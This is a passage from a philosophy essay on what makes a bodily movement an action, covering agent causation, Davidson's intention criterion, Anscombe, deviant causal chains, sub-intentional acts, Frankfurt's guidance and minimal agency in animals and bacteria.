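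Ohmura and colleagues try to give a mechanism for agent causation. They describe a system with a lower level of physical states, such as neural activity, and an upper level of states such as beliefs and desires. Normally the upper level cannot change unless the lower one does, which makes it hard to see how the upper level could start anything. They propose that the upper level combines several functions of the lower one in a way determined by a sequence. The lower level does not fix this sequence, so the sequence can follow its own laws. When the sequence changes, it sets a new target, and feedback adjusts the physical states to match. They suggest that these independent changes at the upper level play the role of "I".

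This is more specific than Chisholm's unmoved mover, but it is unclear whether it solves the problem. In a physical system, something physical has to store the sequence, and we can ask what changes the store. And if one component starts the movement, we still need a reason to say that the whole person, and not just that component, started it.

According to the dissertation *Agent Causation*, Taylor and Chisholm revived the theory of agent causation in the late 1950s and 1960s, but both later abandoned it.

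### Acts of will and Ryle's regress

John Stuart Mill gave a simple version of the view that actions begin with acts of will. He wrote that an action is "not one thing, but a series of two things", a volition followed by an effect. Ginet and McCann add that nothing causes the volition. On this view, my arm going up is an action if a volition causes it in the right way, while a heartbeat is not an action because no volition causes it.

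Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 that this leads to a regress. If a movement is an action only because an act of will causes it, something must also make the act of will an act. If that is another act of will, it requires a third, and so on without end.

Volitionists reply that Ryle has misread their theory, which explains why *bodily movements* are actions but doesn't require a volition behind everything we do. They hold that a volition is an act by its own nature, not because of what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this is why Ryle's objection arguably begs the question.

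The reply stops the regress but doesn't answer the central question of what makes something an act. It simply counts volitions as acts, without explaining how people control them, as opposed to merely having them. It also fits badly with what most philosophers believe about the brain. If volitions are brain events, it would be surprising if nothing caused them.

It is also difficult to use volitions to classify the hard cases. Someone who idly shifts a leg at a desk may not notice a volition before the movement. If we infer that there was one because the shift was an act, we have already assumed the answer to the question we needed the volition to settle, which is whether the shift was an act.

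### Starting something for no reason

Despite these problems, O'Connor, Ginet and E. J. Lowe treat initiation as basic because they think people can start an action for no reason and without any prior intent. In their view, reasons and intentions may influence what someone does, even decisively, but agency comes from the power to initiate, and using that power cannot be reduced to being moved by reasons or intentions.

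The idle shift of a leg seems to be such a case. The person at the desk wasn't trying to get comfortable and had no plan to move, but would probably still say "I moved my leg". Someone who thinks every action involves an intention must either find one here or deny that the shift was an action. On the view that the power to initiate is basic, the person simply moved the leg and need not have had a hidden purpose.

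The view can also allow for reasons to influence action. Chisholm agrees with Reid that we can often predict what people will do from their motives, but never with certainty, because people sometimes rise above their desires. To explain how a motive could influence someone without forcing them, Chisholm describes an official who would never ask for a bribe. But if the official learned that somebody was leaving $10,000 behind the garage, he couldn't bring himself to prevent it. His desire for the money is too weak to make him seek the bribe but strong enough to make him let it happen.

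But a movement that someone makes for no reason and without intent can look exactly like one that a stray nerve signal sets off. Saying that the person started the first movement doesn't explain what makes it their own doing, since that is what we are trying to establish. A better answer comes from Reid, who held that the power to produce an effect implies the power not to produce it. The person at the desk could have kept the leg still, but a heart cannot decide to skip a beat, and acid cannot help dissolving the zinc.

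I think this is the most promising way to develop the view, because it gives us something to check. It also changes the view, since what matters now is the power to hold a movement back, and a movement can start within a person who lacks that power over it. This power is hard to identify in cases like the reader's leg. The reader can stop the bobbing once somebody points it out, but it is unclear whether they had the power to stop it, in the relevant sense, before they noticed it.

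Starting a change may not be necessary for agency either. Ferrero warns against modelling all action on getting a slouching body off the couch. The world, including the inside of our bodies, is already in motion, and much of what agents do is direct that motion. Sometimes this takes no intervention. A sailor whose boat is drifting the right way may only need to watch its course and be ready to correct it. If letting the boat drift is something the sailor does, it is not because the sailor set it moving. Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance, an agent's continuing control over a movement, fits this case better than initiation does.

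## Intention as the mark of action

Attempts to explain how a person, rather than some part of the person, starts a movement repeatedly relied on desires and intentions. So perhaps intention is the mark of action. Davidson counted his stumble as something that happened to him, but it would have been an action if he had stumbled on purpose.

The simplest version of the idea, that people act only when they do something intentionally, is too narrow because people also do things they didn't mean to do. Someone who misreads a sign or miscalculates a sum has done something. Yet nobody can intentionally miscalculate, because a person who deliberately writes down a total they know is wrong hasn't miscalculated.

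### Three ways of spilling coffee

Davidson compares three situations in which someone can truthfully say "I spilled the coffee":

- The speaker tips the cup, meaning to spill the coffee.
- The speaker tips the cup, meaning to spill tea, but the cup turns out to contain coffee.
- Someone jiggles the speaker's hand, and the coffee spills.

Spilling the coffee on purpose is clearly an action, and having it spill because someone jiggled the speaker's hand is clearly not. If the speaker meant to spill the cup but thought it held tea, they did not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it was still something they did.

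In both the tea mistake and the deliberate spill, the speaker intentionally spilled the contents of the cup. Those contents were coffee, so spilling them and spilling the coffee were the same event. In the tea mistake, that event was intentional under the description "spilling the contents of the cup" but not under "spilling the coffee". When somebody jiggles the speaker's hand, there is no description under which the speaker spilled anything intentionally.

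Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what they did was intentional under some description. The "only if" half is the intention criterion.

The same reasoning applies to an officer who aims a torpedo at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. He didn't intentionally sink the *Bismarck*. But sinking it was the same event as his attempt to sink the ship in front of him, and he made that attempt intentionally. So sinking the *Bismarck* was his action. A miscalculation is likewise an action, because the person was intentionally adding up the figures.

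Davidson's criterion mentions descriptions because whether someone did a thing intentionally depends on how we describe it. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although Polonius is the man behind the curtain. We therefore cannot sort actions into intentional and unintentional ones, because the same killing would belong in both groups. We can still distinguish actions from other events, since an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, whichever description we use.

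If I trip on the rug while intentionally walking into the dining room, the criterion might seem to count the trip as an action too, if it is part of my walk. Davidson replies that my walking caused the trip. I did trip myself, in the sense that I did something that made me trip, but the trip was a result of what I did rather than part of it.

The criterion relies on Davidson's view that spilling the contents of the cup and spilling the coffee are one event. Goldman would count two acts here, but he could reach the same verdicts by saying that spilling the coffee is an act because an intentional act generates it.

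Davidson was not fully satisfied with the criterion, because it explains agency through intention, which he thought was even more obscure. Anscombe and the causal theorists have tried to say what makes something intentional.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense, in which the answer gives the agent's reason for acting, from two others. If somebody asks why you think the cafeteria is serving french fries, you might mention the sign outside, which is evidence. If somebody asks why the lights went out, you might mention a blown fuse, which is a cause. If somebody asks why a man left a lecture, you might say that he needed more coffee, which is *his reason* for leaving.

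Explaining intentional action by reasons for acting, and then reasons for acting by intentional action, would be circular. Anscombe therefore looks at answers that reject the question "Why?", such as "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines someone who sprays a lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. This person can easily say why they were spraying the lawn, but can't give a reason for spraying grass killer on it, because they didn't know they were doing so. So they sprayed the lawn intentionally, but did not intentionally spray grass killer on it.

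People also refuse the question when a movement is involuntary. To avoid assuming what "involuntary" means, Anscombe appeals to knowledge without observation. You usually know whether your knee is bent without looking or relying on a sensation such as a tingle. You can know about some of your movements in the same way, including the jerk your body sometimes gives as you fall asleep. But you can't know the cause of that jerk in this way, and Anscombe uses this to define one class of involuntary movements. As Speaks explains, someone who gets up to answer a knock has to hear the knock, but then knows without observation that they are opening the door because of it. A patient doesn't know in this way that the doctor's tap made their leg kick.

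Some answers give a cause that the person does know without observation, but still don't give a reason. One of Anscombe's examples is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled."

Anscombe calls people's knowledge of their own intentional actions "practical knowledge". You may have to look at a blackboard to find out what somebody else is writing on it, but you know what you are writing yourself without looking. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows him around the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man buys, the mistake is in the list, but if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in his shopping. Practical knowledge is like the man's list because it sets the standard for the action.

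Davidson's carbon-copy example shows that it is too strict to require people to know everything they are intentionally doing. A man presses hard on a page, hoping to make ten legible copies, but can't tell whether he is succeeding. If he is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Speaks describes a weaker requirement, suggested by Kieran Setiya, that whenever people do something intentionally, they do at least one thing in the belief that they are doing it. The man meets this requirement because he believes he is writing.

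Davidson accepted a similar requirement. According to *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter, 2015), readers have mostly missed this and assumed that he cared only about what caused an action.

Speaks points out that the weaker requirement does not identify *which* things a person does intentionally. Someone who knowingly flips a switch may alert a burglar unintentionally. This matters less if we only want to know whether an event was someone's action, because then one description that meets the requirement is enough. Speaks also suspects that Anscombe has the explanation backwards. You seem to know that you are walking to the fridge without observing yourself *because* you are doing it intentionally. If so, this kind of knowledge accompanies intentional action but does not make it intentional.

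### "For no particular reason"

Someone at a desk who is asked why they shifted their leg might well say "For no particular reason." If this answer implies that the question doesn't apply, as "I didn't know I was doing that" does, then a great many tiny movements are not intentional. They can be intentional if the answer implies only that the person had no particular reason.

Anscombe thinks that someone who answers "I don't know why I did it" still accepts the question "Why did you do it?" Similarly, if I ask how much money you have in your pocket and you say "None", you have answered my question rather than shown that it was out of place. Singh concludes that for Anscombe, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

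Anscombe adds two qualifications. First, the answer "For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense. If a neighbour carried all their furniture into the garden and gave that answer, we wouldn't understand them. It is much easier to accept from someone who has just shifted a leg. Second, if it were the *only* answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question as "Why?" in Anscombe's sense, and no intentional action either. So a particular intentional act can lack a reason, but only because people do other things for reasons.

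O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rejects the comparison with the pocket. Someone who asks how much money you have doesn't assume that you have any, since the amount can be zero, but someone who asks for your reason assumes that you have one. Answering "No reason" corrects that assumption, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects the assumption behind "Why did you steal the tarts?"

O'Brien argues that someone who raises a hand or drums their fingers for no reason is acting intentionally, because they know what they are doing, control it and use their know-how. O'Brien concludes that Anscombe's test fails. The two disagree about the test, but agree that someone can intentionally do something small and idle for no reason.

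Davidson reaches the same verdict differently. He takes "for no reason" to mean for no *further* reason than wanting to do the thing, so he can still define an intentional action as one done for a reason. O'Brien's example challenges this, because someone can drum their fingers idly without particularly wanting to. Davidson could reply that "wanting" covers even a passing fancy. But if the only evidence that the person wanted to drum their fingers is that they did so intentionally, the want does little to explain the drumming.

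### Reasons as causes

According to the causal theory of action, certain mental states make a movement intentional by causing it in the right way. In Davidson's original 1963 version, these states are a belief and a "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty. Ruth clicked because she wanted the novel and believed that clicking would get it, but that desire and belief gave her no reason to empty her account.

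Davidson's main argument is that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire would give him a reason to go. Davidson thinks we can explain the difference only by saying that the desire for a haircut causes him to go and the desire for cream soda does not.

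Anscombe denies that reasons are causes. As Singh explains, she thinks that when we say a man did something out of love of truth, we are *interpreting* what he did, not reporting what caused it. But this doesn't yet explain how Larry's two desires differ.

Other opponents of the causal theory have tried to explain the difference by what the person would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary ate some asparagus that was both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. These philosophers deny that the facts about what Mary would have done depend on what caused her to eat. Causal theorists will reply that the most obvious explanation of those facts is that her desire to be healthy caused her to eat.

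A. I. Melden raised a different objection, that a cause has to be separate from its effect, while wanting to signal seems logically connected to intentionally signalling. But the connection may lie only in how we describe the two events. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are separate things.

### Why intentions came back

Davidson at first thought that the causal theory could do without intentions as separate mental states. On this view, when we say that James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we are only saying more about why he goes. Davidson later changed his mind because people can intend to do things they never start doing, such as building a squirrel house. In such cases there is no action for the word "intention" to describe, so the intention seems to be a state of the person.

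Davidson also found it hard to believe that this state plays no part once the person begins to act. When someone has written the first letter of the word "action", their attitude towards writing the rest seems the same as it was before they started.

An intention doesn't seem to be just a desire together with a belief. You may want clean teeth, and believe that you need to see a dentist to get them, without intending to go. Michael Bratman argued that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. An intention also isn't a belief that one will succeed, since the man pressing on his carbon paper intends to make ten copies but may doubt that he can.

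Many causal theorists now give intention a central role. In what David Velleman calls "the standard story", a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the movement. Neil Sinhababu still defends the simpler desire-belief account, but the standard story may fit small, idle acts better. Someone who shifts a leg for no particular reason might intend to move it now without wanting to achieve anything by moving it.

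### The nervous climber and the unlucky nephew

The main problem for the causal theory is that the right mental states can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a "deviant causal chain".

Davidson gives the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he doesn't let go intentionally, or even act at all.

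In a case from Chisholm, a nephew wants to inherit a fortune and believes he can by killing his uncle. The thought agitates him, so he drives much too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew's desire to kill his uncle led to the death, but he killed him by accident.

The nephew was driving intentionally, so under Davidson's criterion running over his uncle was something he did, just as sinking the *Bismarck* was something the officer did. But he didn't kill his uncle *intentionally*. The climber's case is a bigger problem for the causal theory, which seems to imply that the climber acted when he didn't.

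Alfred Mele responds to these cases by requiring that forming an intention be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing in between. The climber fails this test because he never formed an intention to let go. Even if he had decided to let go, and horror at the decision had loosened his grip, the horror would have come between his intention and the movement. The nephew also fails, because his wish to kill his uncle led to the death only through his agitation and his driving.

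However, something always comes between an intention and a movement. When Ruth moves her finger, signals travel along her nerves and make her muscles contract. A defender of this repair has to explain why nerve signals are allowed but horror is not. If they answer that nerve signals are part of the normal route, they still have to explain what makes a route normal.

Other philosophers require the movement to be *sensitive* to circumstances. The climber's hand would have opened the same way even if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch that made letting go pointless. By contrast, Ruth would have pressed harder if her mouse button had been stiffer. The nephew's steering responded to bends in the road but not to where his uncle was, so he would have driven past his uncle if he had been standing across the street.

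To count as an action, a movement has to be sensitive to what the person is trying to do and not only to circumstances, since a harder tap on the knee can also produce a bigger kick. This sensitivity can't always require corrections along the way, because some movements, such as a snap of the fingers, are over too quickly. In those cases, we can only ask whether the person would have moved differently if the circumstances had been different from the start.

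Harry Frankfurt thinks it is a mistake to identify action by what happened before the movement, as the causal theory does, rather than by what happens during it. On his view, the person must guide the movement while it is under way. Setiya similarly requires that the person's desire continue to guide the behaviour towards its object. Requiring guidance gives the right result for the climber, who has lost control of his grip, and for the nephew, who isn't steering towards his uncle.

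Guidance is harder to find in very quick acts, and it may not avoid the original problem. If guidance means that a desire keeps causing corrections, we can still ask whether it causes them in the right way. If it means that the *person* makes the corrections, then we have explained one thing a person does by appealing to another.

Hunter points out that the climber lacks practical knowledge of letting go, so Davidson could also have said that this is why the climber didn't act. Hunter isn't sure why Davidson didn't say this, but perhaps he thought a person's awareness of an action was the action itself. The nephew didn't know he was killing his uncle, but that alone can't explain why the killing wasn't intentional. The man with the carbon paper doesn't know he is making ten copies, yet he makes them intentionally.

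Cases like the nephew's may have a simpler solution. Mele and Paul Moser propose that an outcome is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person planned. The nephew hadn't planned to kill his uncle by careless driving. The same goes for an example Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman hadn't planned to kill him that way. The proposal can't require a plan to cover every detail, though, because Ruth has no idea how her order gets from the shop's computer to her bank.

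More recent proposals appeal to attention, or to the detailed intentions that control particular muscle movements, but none is generally accepted. Davidson gave up hope of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Although he couldn't define acting with an intention, he still thought it worthwhile to show that it involves nothing more mysterious than beliefs, desires and actions.

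The failure to find a definition is a bigger problem for the causal theory than for the intention criterion. Everyone in this debate agrees that the climber didn't let go intentionally, so the criterion gives the right answer about him. The causal theory lacks an account of *why* he didn't that doesn't already assume the idea of intentional action. Anscombe would say that this is the wrong kind of account to look for.

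### The legs and the mouse click

| Event | Likely answer to "Why?" | Intentional under some description? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's knee jerks | "The doctor tapped it" | No | Mere movement |
| A reader's leg bobs unnoticed | "I didn't know I was doing that" | No | Mere movement |
| Someone idly shifts a leg | "No particular reason", or "Did I?" | Yes, if they meant to move it | Action if so, and otherwise mere movement |
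| A physiotherapist lifts a patient's leg | "I'm not moving it" (the patient) | Not for the patient, but yes for the physiotherapist | The physiotherapist's action |
| Someone puts out a leg to trip a passer-by | "To trip him" | Yes | Action |
| Ruth clicks "Buy" | "To order the book" | Yes | Action |

The conclusion about the physiotherapist's patient applies only to the lifting of the leg. The patient may be keeping the leg relaxed on purpose, and if so, keeping it relaxed is something the patient does.

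On this view, the leg's bobbing, like the knee jerk, is not an action. It becomes one if the reader notices it and deliberately carries on, even if the leg moves exactly as before. Philosophers who believe in sub-intentional acts, which people do with no intention at all, think the bobbing was something the reader did all along.

When someone shifts a leg idly, their answer to "Why are you moving your leg?" can mislead us, because the question itself tells them that the leg is moving, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about questions of this form. They might say "No particular reason" about a movement they had only just learned of. We need to know whether they meant to move the leg when they moved it, and they may not be able to remember.

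Ruth's click is an easy case, because she meant to order the book. Emptying her account was her action too, although she didn't mean to. If she had clicked on the wrong novel, ordering it would also have been her action, just as sinking the *Bismarck* was the officer's. But if a muscle twitch had pushed her finger down, she would not have acted, even though the shop would have recorded the same order.

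### How small can an action be?

Davidson calls anything a person does intentionally an action, even something as slight as touching somebody's elbow on a whim. He remarks that in everyday speech we usually keep the word for fairly important occasions.

The criterion therefore sets no minimum size for an action. If a surgeon asks a patient to move a toe after an operation, and the patient moves it a millimetre on purpose, the movement is fully intentional. By contrast, when a wave throws the naval officer against a button and a battleship sinks as a result, the officer does not act at all.

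A larger effect also doesn't make an act more intentional. Ruth's finger movement would have been just as intentional if the mouse had been unplugged. Someone who thinks moving a finger is too trivial to show agency in the full sense can't give lack of intention as the reason.

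## Acts that nobody intends: idle movements, habits and animals

Under the intention criterion, a reader whose crossed leg bobs unnoticed is not doing anything with that leg, any more than a patient whose knee jerks at a doctor's tap. That is hard to accept, because the reader stops when somebody points out the bobbing, and might even apologise, whereas no patient apologises for a knee jerk. If the bobbing was something the reader did, the criterion leaves out some of what people do. It may also leave out nearly everything other animals do.

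### The idle tongue

In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy argued that people perform "sub-intentional acts", which are not intentional under any description. For instance, people move their tongues around while reading, or tap a foot to music, without meaning to and often without noticing. Someone who notices their tongue moving can simply stop.

These cases differ from acting for no particular reason. Someone who knowingly drums their fingers can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" with "No reason". The reader with the restless tongue would say "I didn't know I was doing that", an answer that Anscombe took to show that an act was not intentional. The movement isn't intentional under another description either. The naval officer who sank the *Bismarck* by mistake was trying to sink the ship in front of him, but the reader wasn't trying to do anything that turned out to be moving their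 tongue.

O'Shaughnessy still thought that such acts involve something mental. He held that all physical action includes trying, even without an intention, and that trying expresses a desire to act. But it is hard to find evidence of trying in someone who noticed neither the attempt nor the movement.

Helen Steward goes further in "Sub-intentional Actions and the Over-Mentalization of Agency" (2009), using these acts to argue that philosophers have built too much of the mind into the idea of action. As Bianchi explains in *On Action and Integration* (2025), Steward is among the philosophers who take human actions to be exercises of a two-way power, which a person can use or not use. On this view, as on Reid's, moving the tongue would be an act if the reader could have kept it still.

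Breathing is a problem for this test. You can hold your breath for a while once you think about it, but most people would say that unnoticed breathing happens by itself. If being able to stop a movement makes it an act, people are acting with every breath, even in their sleep. Otherwise, being able to stop moving your tongue is not enough to show that moving it was an act.

### Keeping the criterion

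A defender of the intention criterion can deny that the idle movement is an act. Harry Frankfurt takes a similar position in *Identification and externality* (1988). He says that someone who drums their fingers "altogether idly and inattentively" is not passive, because they make the movements themselves. But he counts the drumming only as "being active", not as an action, because he reserves the word "action" for events that involve people's higher faculties.

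This may be a sensible way to use the word "action", but it gives up Davidson's aim of separating what people do from what merely happens to them. If the drummer makes the movements, then the drumming is already something they do, and intention only separates some of the things people do from others. A defender of the original claim has to say that the drumming merely happens to the drummer, much as Descartes said of absent-minded walking.

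Another reply is that the reader has an intention they are barely aware of. People often intend things without paying attention to them, as when a driver changes gear in the middle of a conversation. But changing gear is part of driving home, as the driver would say if asked, whereas moving the tongue isn't part of any larger action. The reader might have had a fleeting intention to move it, but the only evidence for that intention would be that the movement was an act, which is what the defender was trying to show.

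Perhaps a standing intention covers such cases. If everyone intends to stay comfortable, an unnoticed shift in a chair might carry out that intention. Michael Bratman considered a similar idea and, according to Butterfill's *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, thought it unclear whether a general intention to protect yourself from flying objects could explain why catching one is intentional. The proposal also risks counting too many things as acts. Shivering keeps people warm, and they generally intend to stay warm, but shivering is not an act. The defender would have to show that the standing intention helps to produce the shift in the chair but not the shivering.

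A third reply lowers the standard for having an intention. When a person picks up an apple, their motor system has to represent how far each finger should bend and the wrist should turn. Some philosophers call these representations "motor intentions", and the tongue presumably doesn't move without them. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* points out that many of these states belong to the motor system and not to the person, so they can't explain why the movement is the *person's* doing. They are also very different from what Davidson and Anscombe meant by intentions, because a representation of a finger's angle doesn't give anyone a reason to act.

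### Frankfurt's spider

Animals put more pressure on the criterion than idle movements do. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in much the same way because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The first spider is doing something, and the second is not. Butterfill's *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* sets out the argument roughly like this:

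1. In the life of a spider, there is a difference between what the spider does and what merely happens to it.
2. This is the same difference as the one in human life.
3. Spiders do not have intentions.
4. So intention does not explain the difference in spiders.
5. So it does not explain the difference in people either.

Davidson could have rejected the first step. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) notes that Davidson suggested animals can't have the mental states that produce actions, because they have no language. But then a dog that chases someone isn't doing anything, and it becomes hard to explain the practical difference between dodging a dog and dodging a ball.

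A more interesting question is whether spiders have intentions. Butterfill at first told students that no amount of research would turn up a convincing case that they do, but went to check after a first-year student objected.

The next lecture describes an experiment on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. The researchers put each spider on top of a central pole, from which it could see a lure made from a dead spider. They had placed the lure at random on one of two ramps. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, and then climb the correct one of two other poles. The spiders chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one, although they had never taken the route before. Sometimes this meant walking past the wrong pole or setting off directly away from the lure.

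This is good evidence that *Portia* can plan a route. As Butterfill says, it is weaker evidence of intentions, because the spider might plan without having the kind of state that settles what a person is going to do. Still, after these results we shouldn't treat the third step of Frankfurt's argument as obvious.

Even if spiders have no intentions, Butterfill sees a problem for Frankfurt. Some other sort of inner state must then direct a spider's walking. If intentions direct human walking, perhaps there are two similar differences rather than one that people and spiders share. Frankfurt could answer that what they share is control of their movements, however their bodies and brains achieve it. That answer depends on explaining control without appealing to intention.

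### Guidance and the coasting driver

Frankfurt's idea of guidance is meant to do this. He starts from purposive behaviour, which tends to stay on course because some mechanism is ready to correct it when something interferes. If a pebble blocks the walking spider's leg, the spider lifts the leg higher, but when the boy is moving the spider's legs with strings, he has to lift it.

Behaviour can be purposive even when nothing interferes with it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so never brakes or turns the wheel. Gravity alone moves the car, but the driver is still guiding it, because the driver is prepared and able to step in. If the driver had fallen asleep, the car might have followed the same path without anyone guiding it. The same would be true if the brakes and steering had failed without the driver's knowing,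 because the driver would have been prepared to step in but unable to.

Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that it matters that guidance is only a readiness, because if controlling a movement were something the agent did, Frankfurt would be explaining action by appealing to another action. A driver can be ready to brake without doing anything, much as a glass can be fragile without breaking. Di Nucci doesn't deny that intentions and desires play an important part in agency, but argues that being caused by the right ones does not make a movement an action.

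But readiness to correct a movement isn't enough by itself. Carter discusses Frankfurt's example of a person whose pupils widen when the light fades. The movement is purposive, and the body adjusts it as the light changes, but the person doesn't guide it. Frankfurt therefore has to separate mechanisms whose operation counts as the person's guidance from those that merely operate inside the person. This is close to the problem of separating what Ruth starts from what some part of her starts.

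Buehler tries to solve this problem using psychology. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. A bright object that suddenly appears at the edge of its view captures its attention, and that shift is passive. Buehler argues that the difference between guided and captured attention lies in the central executive system, a set of processes that hold a goal in memory, switch between tasks and suppress distractions. These processes bring together the work of many other systems, which is a reason to treat what they control as something the whole animal does. Buehler claims only that this explains how primates guide their visual attention, and conjectures that some central structure plays a similar part in every agent.

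Guidance gives a plausible answer about some idle movements. A person tapping a foot to music will usually speed up when the music does, without noticing either change. The tongue is a harder case because it has no set course. If a sore tooth makes the reader's tongue move differently, it isn't clear whether the reader has corrected the movement or just made another one.

### Hyman on the whole and its parts

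John Hyman thinks that to act is simply to cause a change, so he also has to explain why pumping blood is my heart's act and not mine. According to Bianchi, Hyman's answer is that a change is the act of a whole human being only if it results from the person's motor and cognitive systems working together, each contributing to the ends of the whole organism. Walking comes about in this way, but a heartbeat doesn't.

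Hyman's model for this is an institution. A university awards degrees through the combined work of its lecturers, offices and examination boards, none of which can award one alone. We need not look for one part that *is* the university. Hyman thinks that philosophers who identify the agent with the will have made the mistake of looking for such a part in people.

The theory admits many acts that people don't intend. Hyman's list includes:

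- ducking to avoid a blow, or adjusting one's posture to keep one's balance;
- verbal tics, such as helplessly repeating what someone else has just said;
- talking in one's sleep;
- smiling, scowling, shrugging, and laughing or crying out.

Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Ducking seems to be something people do, and Kent Bach used it as an example of an act too automatic to be intentional. But people with verbal tics might say that the words come out against their will, and it is not obvious that Hyman is right to disagree.

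Hyman argues that even if every human act came from an intention, it wouldn't follow that intention is what makes it an act. If everything people did were selfish, selfishness would accompany every act but wouldn't explain why it was an act. This is a fair point, but a defender of intention can reply that intention, unlike selfishness, has an obvious connection with being in charge of a movement.

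Bianchi accepts most of Hyman's approach but argues that the theory leaves out some acts and counts too many other changes as acts. It leaves out purely mental acts, such as working out that an argument about justice is unsound, because they don't seem to need the motor system. Some evidence suggests that mental acts do involve it. For example, people's speech muscles contract slightly when they imagine speaking, and patients with Parkinson's disease are slow at imagining movements as well as at making them. Bianchi replies that the muscle activity may be a by-product of the thinking, and that the studies mostly concern thoughts *about* movement, so they don't show that anyone needs the motor system to think about justice.

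Hyman could drop the motor system from the requirement for mental acts. But the cognitive system also combines the colour and shape of a cup into a single image, which nobody thinks of as something a person does. When an insult upsets you, your cognitive system has to interpret it, yet becoming upset is something you undergo. Bianchi finds a similar problem in Hyman's original version. When a snake frightens someone, it triggers changes throughout their body that involve both cognitive and motor systems, but the person doesn't bring these changes about.

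Bianchi's repair requires the executive system to bring the other systems together, which is close to Buehler's account of guidance. This excludes heartbeats, knee jerks and passive breathing, and includes calculating in one's head. Bianchi argues that it also includes ducking. A boxer who avoids a punch is keeping track of an opponent, ignoring the crowd and suppressing the urge to blink, even without deciding to duck. Bianchi says we would need to find out whether the executive system is involved in sleep talking.

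The repair works less well for the acts that started the debate. The executive system keeps people on task and suppresses distractions. When a reader's tongue moves, the executive system is presumably keeping the reader focused on the book, and the tongue seems to move because nothing is keeping it still. If so, the movement is not the reader's act under either Bianchi's theory or Davidson's.

### Coffee, tennis and bears

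Someone who thinks action requires intention might accept idle movements as exceptions because they are so slight. In *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025), Carruthers argues that much larger stretches of behaviour are also unintentional, and that people don't notice because they are so quick to explain what they do by their beliefs and desires.

One of Carruthers's examples is a person who stumbles into the kitchen each morning, takes down the grinder and the pot, and makes coffee. If asked why, the person will say they wanted coffee and knew they had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this is false. The person had that goal when the habit was forming, but now the sight of the kitchen triggers the whole sequence without any goal, conscious or unconscious. The explanation comes from the ability people use to make sense of one another's behaviour, which they also automatically apply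 to themselves.

Some fast, skilled actions are similar. A professional tennis serve can reach the receiver in about half a second, and what the eye detects takes nearly that long to reach consciousness. The receiver must therefore choose between forehand and backhand, and start the stroke, before consciously seeing much of the ball's flight. A separate, faster visual system guides the movement. A receiver who says afterwards, "I saw it coming to my backhand, so I decided to hit it cross-court", is probably describing a conscious decision that never took place.

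Strong emotion can have the same effect. When a bear comes out from behind a bush, a hiker may turn and run before they can stop themselves. The hiker will later say, "I wanted to get to safety", but Carruthers thinks that an urge to run, set off by an unconscious judgement of danger, directly caused the movement.

The tennis example is the weakest objection to Davidson's criterion, which requires only that the stroke be intentional under at least one description. The player intended to return the serve, which meets the criterion even if the player never decided to hit a backhand. Pears said much the same about the experienced typist.

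The coffee example is less clear. Carruthers relies on the claim that no goal was at work on that particular morning, but someone who would stop and look for another tin if the first were empty seems to have some goal. A follower of Anscombe would add that people making coffee usually know they are making it, and that intentional action doesn't require a separate goal-state behind the movement.

Another of Carruthers's examples is harder to explain away. Someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors and switches on the light. The light triggers their bedtime routine, and a moment later they find themselves brushing their teeth. If asked why, they might say, "I didn't realise I was." Yet they picked up the brush, put toothpaste on it and moved it around their mouth, adjusting to the shape of their teeth. It would be very strange to say that this merely happened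 to them. A defender can say that they intentionally moved the brush and only lost track of their larger plan, but the person would probably deny having had any intention to move the brush.

Carruthers's hiker is also a problem for Bianchi. Carruthers counts the hiker's flight as an action, and says that strong emotion can start such movements quickly enough to escape executive control. If both claims are right, coordination by the executive system isn't necessary for action either.

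### How little is enough?

If people can act without intentions, creatures that never have intentions might act too. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for the least demanding form of agency and argue that a swimming bacterium meets them all. The bacterium senses sugar in the water and tends to keep going while the concentration rises. It turns more often when the concentration falls, so on the whole it moves towards food.

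An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by continually making and repairing its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together. A gas in a container doesn't, because the container sets its limits. A desk, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

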